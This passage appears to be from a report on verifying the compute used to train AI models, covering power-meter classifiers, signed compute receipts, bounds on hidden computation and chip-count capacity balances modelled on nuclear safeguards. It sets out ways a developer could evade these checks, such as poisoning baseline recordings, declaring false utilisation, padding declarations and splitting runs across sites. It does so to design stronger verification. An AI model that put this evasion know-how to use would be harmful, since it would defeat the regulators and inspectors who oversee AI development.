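The classifier detects whether a chip is training, not how many operations it performs, so it can improve only the chip-hours estimate in the formula. Suppose a data centre uses 6 million chip-hours for training and 4 million for customers. With the published error rates, the classifier would attribute about 6.06 million chip-hours to training, an error of 1%. If the developer disguised 2 million of the training hours and the classifier identified only 43% of them, it would miss about 1.1 million, or 19% of the training. Even that error is comparable to an error of five or six percentage points in utilisation.

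### Readings that a developer could forge

These results assume that the readings are genuine, but a developer that owns its chips could forge the readings or replay ones recorded during harmless work. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and say a working system would need a way to read the chips without interference from the developer, digital signatures on the readings, and protection for the monitoring software itself. They compared the chips' reported power with a plug-in meter for 49 workloads on one desktop computer, but this tested only accuracy with an honest operator.

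An inspector could measure a chip's electricity supply from outside instead of relying on the chip's own reporting. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that measures the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip. A classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish between training, the use of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models not in its training data.

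Such a classifier still needs examples of the disguises a developer might use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded what the declared work looked like (running a finished model and idling) and had the monitor flag anything different. In tests on one chip with a small model, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

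The method's weak point is that the inspector records declared work on the developer's chips. If the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will classify training as normal. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 samples of declared work. Adding 18 samples of training made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely, without causing extra alarms that might have revealed the problem. Falsified data from past inspections can raise the IAEA's alarm threshold in the same way.

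*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a third option for cases where the inspector trusts neither the computer nor the chip, which is to measure how long calculations and memory operations take. These times change when a chip is busy with something else, so the method gives signs of activity but, like the others, does not count operations.

### Signed measurements and receipts

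The most direct solution would be a chip that measures its own activity and signs the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. Each chip would contain a meter for clock cycles or some other indicator of activity, ideally in a protected area that the owner's software cannot alter. The chip would digitally sign each measurement with a secret key stored on it. An inspector could then use the matching public key to confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody had changed it since.

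If each of 4,096 chips issued one signed measurement of this kind an hour, a 90-day run would produce 8.8 million of them, and adding them up would give the run's total compute. The inspector would no longer have to estimate productive hours or utilisation, which caused the large gaps in the Apertus example.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version in which the hardware itself would add up the compute used. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor that has access to all the data entering and leaving the chip. These processors would combine their records and issue a single signed statement, for instance that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. The inspector would learn nothing else about the run. If anyone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase its secret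 key and could no longer sign anything.

Receipts would leave some of the earlier problems unsolved. A meter inside the chip records hardware operations, so the inspector would need another way to subtract recomputation and failed work. A meter that recorded only clock cycles would not count operations, because a chip also uses cycles while it waits for data. O'Gara and colleagues list what to measure as an open question.

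A developer could also hand over only some of the receipts. If the meter keeps a running total that can only go up, a missing receipt from one chip leaves a visible gap. But an inspector who does not know that a chip exists will not notice that its receipts are missing, so O'Gara and colleagues also want a way to verify which chips belong to a cluster. They warn that developers might spread a run over several data centres or tamper with the meters.

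Parts of the technology already exist. According to O'Gara and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 has built-in hardware that encrypts the data it exchanges with the rest of the computer, so a single chip can run a protected job. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that this protection did not yet extend to jobs on several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support them. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their proposal was feasible, but said it would take a concerted research effort to get it ready for production.

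Compute receipts do not seem to have been in use by mid-2026. Rahman and Tajdari, writing that year, still treated trustworthy chip readings as something hardware engineers had yet to deliver, and counting operations would require more than the nine readings they used. Some versions of the receipts might not need new chips. O'Gara and colleagues think software updates could add some mechanisms to existing hardware by using its security features, but they do not say whether these would include a reliable count of operations.

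## Energy use: what a power meter can say about the number of operations

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, so an inspector who doesn't trust a developer's logs could try to work out the number of operations from the electricity used. The inspector could clamp a meter around a cable outside the servers, where the developer's software cannot change the reading. This would give the paired test an independent second value. Converting energy into operations is hard, though, because a chip can use very different amounts of energy for the same number of operations.

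### Energy per operation

Part of a chip's power draw grows with the amount of computation and part of it does not:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts (joules per second), F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, the power the equipment draws even when it computes nothing. If an inspector knew r and P₀, they could subtract P₀ from P and divide by r to get F. The result would be the number of hardware operations per second, including any recomputation.

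But r is not a fixed property of a chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard physics of computer chips, which gives:

r = α × k × V²

A chip calculates by switching circuits between two voltage levels. V is the supply voltage, and k is the capacitance of the circuits involved in one operation, meaning how much charge they can hold per volt. The factor α is the share of those circuits that switch.

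The number format affects k, because an operation on 32-bit numbers involves more circuitry than one on 8-bit numbers. Memory traffic also affects k, since fetching a number from the chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from storage next to the calculating units. The data values affect α, because a circuit uses most of its energy when a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back. The voltage depends on the clock speed, since chips generally need a higher voltage to run faster. Clock speed has no other effect on r, because doubling it at the same voltage doubles both the operations per second and the power above the chip's overhead.

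Kimpson and colleagues measured three of these effects on an Nvidia A100 chip. They had it multiply matrices, the calculation that makes up most of AI training, in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory traffic.

| Factor | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88 | Measured |
| Memory traffic | 1.04 | Measured |
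| Voltage | About 1.5 | Estimated from typical chip voltages |

Across all 60 combinations, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules). For 16-bit numbers alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Memory traffic had little effect because this calculation reuses each number many times. Kimpson and colleagues expect memory traffic to matter much more for work that mainly moves data.

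Other researchers have also found that data values have a large effect on power use. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when the same program ran on matrices of the same size but with different numbers in them. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the version that drew more power also ran about 4% slower, so the difference in energy per calculation was about 74%. A 2024 study cited in the Olmo-core paper found power changes of nearly 40%.

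Suppose an inspector's meter shows that a group of A100s used 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) on a run with 16-bit numbers. That corresponds to 8.2 × 10^24 operations at 2.19 picojoules per operation, or 1.6 × 10^25 at 1.10 picojoules. The same reading therefore fits both a run below the EU threshold and one well above it.

Energy use in an honest run would probably vary less than this. In the tests by Kimpson and colleagues, energy use was near the top of the range for random numbers meant to resemble real training data, and lowest for matrices filled with zeros. The full range matters if the inspector has to allow for a developer who wants to distort the meter reading.

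### How accurately sensors and meters measure power

The power readings in Nvidia's management software come from a sensor built into each chip. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 chips and compared the readings from those in their laboratory with readings from an external meter. They found an error of roughly ±5% of the reading, or about 35 watts for a chip drawing 700 watts, rather than the ±5 watts given in Nvidia's documentation.

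Each sensor's error followed a nearly perfect straight line, but the line differed from chip to chip with no clear pattern. The error is systematic for a single chip, but across many chips the errors could partly cancel. If the errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 2.5%, the total for 4,096 equally loaded chips would typically be off by only about 0.04%. Yang and colleagues warn that the errors could cancel but are not guaranteed to.

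The sensors on the A100 and the newer H100 also measure power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, and those on the older V100 for half the time. When Yang and colleagues gave an A100 a load that rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, the errors in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Spacing out the repetitions, so that the sensor measured different parts of the cycle, brought the standard deviation below 5%. Over a training run of several weeks, the samples would probably cover all parts of the work, and most of this error should average out. New readings appear only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents a faster open-source meter.

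External meters can be much more accurate. The inexpensive device that Yang and colleagues used has a rated error of 0.1 volts and 0.5 amperes, or at most about 2% for a chip that draws 600 watts at 12 volts. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a calibrated laboratory meter, attached to a server with four H100s, that has a rated accuracy of 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. With the ranges used there, a reading of 1,000 watts would be accurate to about 2.3 watts, or 0.2%. The error of a good meter is much smaller than the twofold range in energy per operation.

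A meter outside the server also records the power used by processors, memory and fans. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared on-board and external readings for two chip models. The on-board and external readings rose and fell together almost exactly, and the rest of the server added a constant amount. A meter for a whole building would also record the power used for cooling and lost in converting electricity to lower voltages, both of which can vary.

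### Power and utilisation in honest runs

Enskat and Wiesner mainly wanted to find out how closely power follows utilisation when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. They did almost 3,000 short training runs on six chip models from Nvidia and AMD, varying the language model, number format, passage length and batch size (how many passages the chip processes at once). For each chip model, they fitted a straight line that predicts power from utilisation.

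Fitting one line per chip model gave average errors of 3.5% to 13.7%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the average error to about 1%. This is close to the variation between repeats of the same run, so there was little room for further improvement.

An inspector has to work backwards from power to utilisation, which magnifies the errors. On the A100, power rose by 4.49 watts for each percentage point of utilisation. At the largest batch size, the chip averaged 307 watts and 28% utilisation. A single line for the A100 had an average error of 11%, which at 307 watts is about 34 watts, or 7.5 percentage points of utilisation. The estimated number of operations would therefore be off by about 27%. A 1% error in power would shift the estimate by only 2% to 3%, if the slope was similar.

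The errors grow because a chip draws much of its power no matter how much it computes. At the smallest batch size, the A100 spent most of its time waiting for data, so its utilisation was 0.4%, but it still drew 189 watts. At the largest batch size, utilisation was 70 times higher but power was only 62% higher. Large training runs rarely spend so much time waiting, but chips that run finished models for customers often do, so an inspector could not use the same conversion from energy to operations for both.

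To get the error down to 1%, the inspector would have to know the number format and batch size, which would normally come from the developer. The inspector would also have to allow for recomputation, which uses energy but does not raise utilisation as Enskat and Wiesner calculate it. Their runs used one chip at a time, so their measurements leave out the power that chips in a large cluster use to exchange results.

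### An estimate from two chips

In 2026, an experiment called "FLOP Around and Find Out" tried to estimate operation counts directly from power readings. It used a workstation with two Nvidia V100 chips and simulated training by having language models of different shapes process random tokens. The researcher ran 88 set-ups ten times each, varying such things as model size, passage length and batch size. Standard software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices.

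The estimator had no access to the training program. Its first version used three signals: the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was, and how much data they sent each other. It calculated the number of operations like this:

operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) / energy per operation

The researcher fitted the constants in this formula to a random two-thirds of the set-ups, tested the estimator on the remaining third, and repeated this 200 times with different splits. The last column of the table is our own conversion, which assumes that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

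| Estimator | Median error on set-ups not used for fitting | Equivalent standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with all three signals | 15.1% | 22% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% | 19% |
| Small neural network with all three signals and the run's duration | 10.4% | 15% |

The two extra signals made the formula slightly worse. The researcher saw this as good news because an inspector might then need only a power meter. But the three-signal formula was off by more than 20% for many set-ups, even after the researcher took the median over all tests of each set-up. Such an error is systematic for that kind of model, probably because the energy per operation depends on the model's shape.

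The researcher then played a dishonest developer and tried to mislead the estimator without altering the readings or using more than twice the chip-hours of an honest run. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. An error of that size would make a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP look like 9.4 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. The neural network, which had been the most accurate estimator on honest runs, was the easiest to mislead.

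These figures are at best a rough guide to how well an inspector would do at a real data centre. The V100 is several generations old, and a large run uses thousands of chips rather than two. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, not from an external meter. All runs used 16-bit numbers, and the researcher left out set-ups that kept the chips less than 80% busy. The same person designed the estimator and attacked it, and a separate team might have found more damaging attacks or better defences. The researcher did not test whether the misleading runs would have produced a useful model.

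### The most computation that a power reading could miss

An experiment like this tests only the attacks that someone thought of. Kimpson and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit that does not depend on a particular attack. Their hidden-compute bound, β, is the most extra computation a chip could have done while its energy use still fit the declared work, expressed as a fraction of the chip's peak capacity.

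Two assumptions favour the inspector. The first is that nobody can forge the meter's readings and the meter has no lasting error. The second is that the declared work took place, which the inspector would have to confirm in another way, such as re-execution. All the quantities below are numbers of hardware operations.

The first limit on hidden work is the energy budget. The energy used over a period is:

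E = r_dec × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E₀

C_dec is the number of declared operations and C_hid the number of hidden ones. The average energy per operation is r_dec for the declared work and r_hid for the hidden work, and E₀ is the energy used by the overhead. The inspector knows only E and C_dec.

Suppose that r_dec could plausibly be anywhere between r_lo and r_hi, and that the overhead could be anywhere between E₀,lo and E₀,hi. An honest operator might then use as much as r_hi × C_dec + E₀,hi. To avoid accusing honest operators, the inspector can raise the alarm only above that amount. The worst case for the inspector is an operator whose declared work and overhead actually used the least energy possible. That operator could spend the difference on hidden work:

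spare energy = (r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + (E₀,hi − E₀,lo)

Dividing the spare energy by r_min, the lowest energy that a hidden operation could take, gives the largest number of hidden operations the energy budget allows. To express this as a fraction of capacity, Kimpson and colleagues divide it by C_max, the number of operations the chip could have performed at peak speed in the declared number format. This gives:

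β_energy = [h × (r_hi − r_lo) + ΔP₀ / F_max] / r_min

Here h = C_dec / C_max is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, ΔP₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead power, and F_max is the chip's peak speed in operations per second. The more work an operator declares, the more uncertain the energy use expected from an honest declaration becomes, and the more hidden work could fit within that uncertainty.

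The second limit is capacity. The declared work occupies the chip for at least a share h of the period, so the hidden work has to fit into the rest:

β_capacity = (1 − h) × γ

The factor γ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared format. On an A100, γ is 2 if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers.

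Hidden work has to stay within both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. As h increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls, and β is largest where they cross. The operator chooses h, so the inspector has to assume this worst case. If the energy limit is written as s × h + b, where s is its slope and b is the part that comes from the overhead, the value at the crossing is:

β = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

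### Results on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured most of these quantities on a single A100 and took the peak speeds from Nvidia's specifications.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r_lo, r_hi | Lowest and highest energy per declared operation, 16-bit | 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules |
| r_min | Lowest energy per hidden operation, 8-bit | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔP₀ | Difference between highest and lowest overhead | 41.2 watts |
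| F_max | Peak speed, 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second |
| γ | Peak speed with 8-bit numbers relative to 16-bit | 2 |

To find the range of the overhead power, they measured the idle chip in five states, such as cold or just after heavy work. It drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, and they widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for sensor error. To find r_min, they added known amounts of computation to a ten-second period and measured how much the energy use rose. The resulting value is lower than the average energy per operation, because a running chip draws its overhead power with or without the added computation.

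With these values β is 1.16, and the worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. In one day, an A100 could perform 2.7 × 10^19 16-bit operations. If the operator declares 42% of that, uncertainty about energy per operation leaves about 12.4 million joules that could power hidden work, and uncertainty about overhead leaves another 3.6 million. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the total is enough for 3.1 × 10^19 hidden operations, or 1.16 times the capacity. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses a faster number format than the one that defines the capacity.

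A declared share of 42% is not unusual for a training run, so the worst case does not require the operator to behave strangely. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, β would be 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this restriction realistic for an operator secretly training an advanced model, because they do not think such training would succeed with 8-bit numbers.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that a real operator might not be able to reach. The formula uses the worst value of every quantity at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. The chip also didn't reach its official peak speeds in the tests, and using the measured speeds lowers β to 0.91.

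To measure how much work can be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used about the same energy, but one also did hidden work. In the largest case that still passed the energy test, the declared work used 21.6% of capacity and the hidden work 41%, so the chip performed almost three times as many operations as declared. The real limit on hidden work for this kind of chip is between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure would be enough to hide most of a run.

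### What more information would add

An inspector may know more than the meter reading and the declared number format. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far β falls as they add knowledge or assumptions, each on top of the previous ones.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | What changes in the formula | β |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | Starting point | 1.16 |
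| How much energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | r_hi − r_lo falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Hidden work needs as much energy as a real language model | r_min rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold during the period | ΔP₀ falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

In the second row, the inspector repeats the declared work on trusted hardware and measures the energy it takes. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are exactly alike. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s and got results that agreed to within 2% to 3%, but they did not test other chip models. The 0.05 picojoules in the table is therefore an assumption. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, β would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

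Rerunning the work also helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, since a different speed can change the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say that inspectors have no usable way to observe the clock speed yet, though an antenna near the servers might one day detect it. Without knowing the clock speed, β stays at about 1, so the rerun adds almost nothing to the energy check.

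The largest proportional reduction, in the third row, depends on what the hidden work is. The original figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which has no practical use. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also measured part of a real language model, running in 8-bit numbers on real text. Each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same spare energy would be enough for only a fifth as many hidden operations. However, they tested just two configurations of one model and do not claim that all useful computation needs this much energy. The reduction also assumes that the hidden operations need this much energy, which the inspector could not check because the work is hidden.

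About 70% of the final 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If the inspector could measure the overhead directly with a trusted instrument, β would fall to 0.030.

Because β is a fraction of the chip's capacity, hidden work can be a larger fraction of the declared run than β. If the declared work takes up 40% of capacity, for example, the formula still allows hidden work of 4.8% of capacity under all four conditions, which is about 12% of the declared computation.

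### The effect of an imperfect meter

All these values assume a perfect meter, and calibration errors in a real one would make β larger. As a rough calculation, suppose a meter could be off by 1% in either direction and the chip draws 400 watts. The inspector would have to raise the alarm threshold by 4 watts in case the meter reads too high. If the meter reads 4 watts too low instead, the operator can use 8 watts more than a perfect meter would allow. Adding these 8 watts to ΔP₀ gives the following values.

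| Possible calibration error | β with only the number format checked | β under all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 0.059 |
| 1% | 1.18 | 0.069 |
| 5% | 1.28 | 0.11 |

A more accurate meter would therefore barely help an inspector who knows only the number format. But for an inspector who meets all the other conditions, a 5% meter error would almost double the computation that could stay hidden.

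These figures may not hold in a data centre for two other reasons. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with the chip's own counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the power cable would also record cooling and conversion losses, making the overhead less certain. They also did not test different clock speeds, so an operator who controls the clock might be able to hide more than their figures suggest.

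They also have no formula yet for many chips behind one meter. Deriving one is difficult because the amount of computation that could stay hidden depends on how the operator divides the declared work among the chips. Multiplying the result for one A100 by the number of chips in a cluster would therefore give only a rough idea of the total.

### Detecting that training takes place

A power meter is much better at showing that training is happening than at measuring how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of a whole facility and looked for the rhythm of a large training run. In each training step, thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Chips running finished models for customers also make power fluctuate, but less regularly.

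The rhythm drifts over time, for instance when a faulty chip slows all the others. A test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% of runs with a small drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a method that can follow a slowly changing frequency. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

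A fairly simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, the detection rate fell to 32%, because the averaging removed most of the rise and fall in power within each step.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a method that combines a whole day's results, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. They used it on runs whose operator was trying to avoid detection. The best attempt hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the method still detected 87% of those runs within a day. In experiments with a small language model, avoiding detection also required 93% to 267% more compute to train the model equally well.

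The evidence comes from simulations, because Kimpson and colleagues had no power data from a real facility. They based their model of training's power use on published measurements, but they devised their model of power use for serving customers themselves and did not check it against real data. Training that the facility is allowed to do could also set off the alarm, as could other equipment or computing jobs whose power use has a similar rhythm.

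The rhythm shows how often the chips complete a training step, but not how many operations they perform in each one. To estimate the size of a run, the inspector would still have to use total energy, with the uncertainty described above.

A power meter might still help to check a declared run. In an earlier example, a developer trained a model for 100 days but reported only 60. If a meter had recorded the training rhythm for all 100 days, the developer would have to explain the other 40. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this use, and those days could belong to another, permitted run. Duration is also only one factor in the hardware-based formula.

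## Chip counts: accounting for everything a data centre could have computed

A power meter may show how long a cluster was training, but the hardware-based formula also requires the number of chips. Multiplying that number by time and the peak speed of each chip gives an upper limit on what a site could have computed. Inspectors can then subtract the work the owner declared and check whether the remaining capacity would have been enough for an unreported run or an unreported part of a declared one.

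*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips suit this kind of accounting better than the other things AI developers need. Data sets and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses, whereas large numbers of AI chips are bulky and fairly specialised. The paper is about verifying agreements between states that may be determined to cheat, which is a harder problem than a regulator faces with most companies.

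### The ceiling

Leaving utilisation out of the hardware-based formula gives the ceiling:

ceiling = N × L × H

N is again the number of chips, L the time in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip. The calculations below use a reference cluster of 100,000 Nvidia A100 chips over 90 days. The A100 is an old chip, but Kimpson and colleagues made their power measurements on it, so the same example can serve for both checks. At its 16-bit peak speed the ceiling is:

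100,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 3.12 × 10^14 = 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

No real training run gets close to this. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP that count towards training. Each additional percentage point of utilisation adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so five points add 1.2 × 10^25, more than the EU threshold. An inspector who has counted every chip correctly but can't tell 40% utilisation from 45% therefore can't rule out an extra run of that size.

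The problem grows with the hardware. On 100,000 H100 chips, which are about three times as fast, five percentage points would equal 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The legal thresholds are fixed amounts, like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, so the same percentage error can hide more prohibited computation as data centres grow.

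The ceiling is most useful for showing that a site could not have carried out a given training run. In 90 days, 1,000 A100s cannot perform more than 2.4 × 10^24 16-bit operations, however well their owner runs them. Reaching the EU threshold in that time would take at least 4,100 chips at peak speed, or about 10,300 at 40% utilisation. Scher and Thiergart would use limits of this kind to exempt small sites from further monitoring, but they warn that developers are getting better at training one model across several locations. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one site with 100,000, and an inspector who exempted each of them separately would miss the run.

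### Subtracting the declared work

For larger sites, the owner has to show that too little capacity is left over for a violation. The calculation, here called the capacity balance, is:

unexplained capacity = ceiling − declared training − declared serving of users − verified idle time

All the terms have to be in the same unit. Owners declare training in operations, but inspectors can more easily measure how long chips were active. Baker and colleagues convert operations into chip-hours:

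chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The reference cluster has 216 million chip-hours, and an A100 running at peak speed performs 1.12 × 10^18 operations an hour. Suppose the owner declares a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP and 60 million chip-hours spent serving users, and inspectors have verified that another 20 million chip-hours were idle. This leaves 136 million chip-hours for the training run. Whether the run accounts for all of them depends on the utilisation the inspectors assume.

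| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours the declared run needs | Chip-hours left over | Largest extra run that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 152.6 million | −16.6 million | None |
| 40% | 133.5 million | 2.5 million | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 45% | 118.7 million | 17.3 million | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% | 106.8 million | 29.2 million | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The cluster could not have done all the declared work at 35% utilisation, so the owner must have either overstated the work or run the chips more efficiently. At 50% utilisation, the cluster could have done the declared work and also an undeclared training run well above the EU threshold.

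Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector assume a high utilisation, so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by running its chips better than expected. But an honest developer that achieved only 40% would then appear to have 29 million unexplained chip-hours. To avoid false alarms, they suggest using the best utilisation that similar clusters have achieved in practice instead of a large overestimate. The inspecting side could also help the developer reach that level, perhaps with compensation. They acknowledge that this would be politically awkward because it would transfer technology to a possible rival.

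Here too, a developer can conceal an underreport by declaring a false utilisation figure. If a run actually used 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, the developer could declare 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 32%, and both would account for the same 133.5 million chip-hours. An inspector therefore can't detect the underreport from the chip-hour balance without independent evidence about utilisation.

### Serving users, padding and other ways to fill the balance

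The hours spent serving users are harder to check than the training hours. Baker and colleagues say that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of AI work, and a developer may have good reasons to run its chips inefficiently, such as answering users quickly. Suppose the chips in the example could have done their 60 million chip-hours of serving in 30 million by handling more requests at once. The developer could use the other 30 million for training and, at 40% utilisation, perform another 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

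A developer could also pad its declarations with work that never took place. Baker and colleagues describe how it could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or hand over a program containing calculations that its chips skipped. Inspectors could look for near-duplicate jobs and examine programs for unnecessary calculations, but Baker and colleagues expect the second check to be particularly difficult.

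They also describe two versions of the balance that rely less on an assumed utilisation. In one, inspectors estimate total hardware operations from power readings and limit how many a developer may perform for each operation that counts. The strictest limit would forbid recomputation, which would make training considerably less efficient. The power-based estimate would also have the large errors described in the previous section. In the other version, inspectors accept a chip-hour only if its power draw or data traffic matches the pattern they expect from the declared work. Baker and colleagues think a developer might be able to fit the work into fewer hours while preserving the pattern, but say this still needs research.

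Scher and Thiergart suggest making some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Inspectors would divide them into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still send text to users, but could not exchange training results with other groups quickly enough to take part in a large run. If the 60 million serving hours in the example took place on such chips, the inspector could subtract all those hours without estimating how many operations the chips performed.

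Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if governments need a check soon, because it requires only modified network equipment, cameras and inspections. However, the limits might also prevent honest owners from using their chips to serve images or video. Training methods that need less communication could make the limits ineffective.

### How far the comparison with nuclear material goes

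The capacity balance works like the calculation of material unaccounted for (MUF) at a nuclear plant. The ceiling corresponds to the plant's starting material plus what it received, the declared work to shipments, and the unexplained capacity to MUF. A developer that overstates its serving hours is much like a plant operator who overstates a shipment. In both cases the books balance until an inspector checks the declared items independently, which is the purpose of MUF − D.

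Inspectors have to confirm idle chip time while it is happening, because an unused chip-hour can't be measured afterwards the way unused plutonium in a plant can. Baker and colleagues suggest metering each server's electricity supply and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Such meters can distinguish an idle chip from a busy one fairly easily, since the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew less than 100 watts when idle.

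Because unused capacity is lost, a dishonest owner can't save up idle chip-hours in January and use them all in March, the way a thief can collect plutonium a few grams at a time. But a developer can save a partly trained model. In the 40% row of the table, the spare capacity is enough for 1.1 × 10^24 operations every 90 days. A developer that used all of it and kept the weights each time would pass the EU threshold in the tenth period, after about two and a half years. At 45% it would need only two periods. As with slow thefts of plutonium, inspectors would have to add up the balances over time as well as test each one.

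The errors are also larger than in nuclear accounting. The nuclear plant in the earlier example could calculate its balance to within about 0.5% of the material it handled. If an inspector of the reference cluster compared operations directly with the ceiling, about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would be missing even if the owner was honest, because the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. Working in chip-hours removes this gap only because the inspector assumes a utilisation in the conversion.

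The nuclear accounting method works much better for chips than for their computations. The number of chips at a site at the start of a year, plus deliveries, minus chips sold or scrapped, should equal the number at the end. Chips don't disappear in normal use, and each can have its own serial number, so in principle the expected and actual counts can match exactly.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart describe inspections and remote location checks, both of which need some cooperation from the owner. Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from outside. Its chip-sales *Methodology* relies on company accounts, and its data-centre *Methodology* relies mainly on satellite images and permits. The table gives the error of each method.

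| Method | What it shows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a random sample | Whether registered chips are at the site | Less than 1% missing, with 95% confidence, if 300 sampled chips are all there (calculated here) |
| Timed signals to the chip | Roughly where a registered chip is | "Relatively low precision", with no figure |
| Sales and revenue records | Chips sold, by type and quarter | Usually about a factor of 1.5 either way (90% interval) |
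| Satellite images of cooling equipment | Power available to a site's computers | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases |

Owners would register every chip and its location. Inspectors would then visit each site and look for a random sample of the registered chips. If 1% of the chips in the reference cluster were missing, the owner could have moved those 1,000 chips elsewhere, where they could perform about 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Cameras would have to show that no chips leave between visits.

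A sample drawn from the register cannot reveal chips that the owner never registered. To find those, inspectors would also have to pick chips in the building and look them up in the register. To make sure that a data centre has no hidden rooms, Baker and colleagues would borrow another IAEA practice, in which inspectors check a plant's design during construction. However, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

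In a remote location check, several servers around the world send a signal to a chip and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 km of the server. This can show that a chip hasn't moved to another continent, but not that it is still in the same building. To prove that the reply came from the right chip, each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from current chips and fake the location.

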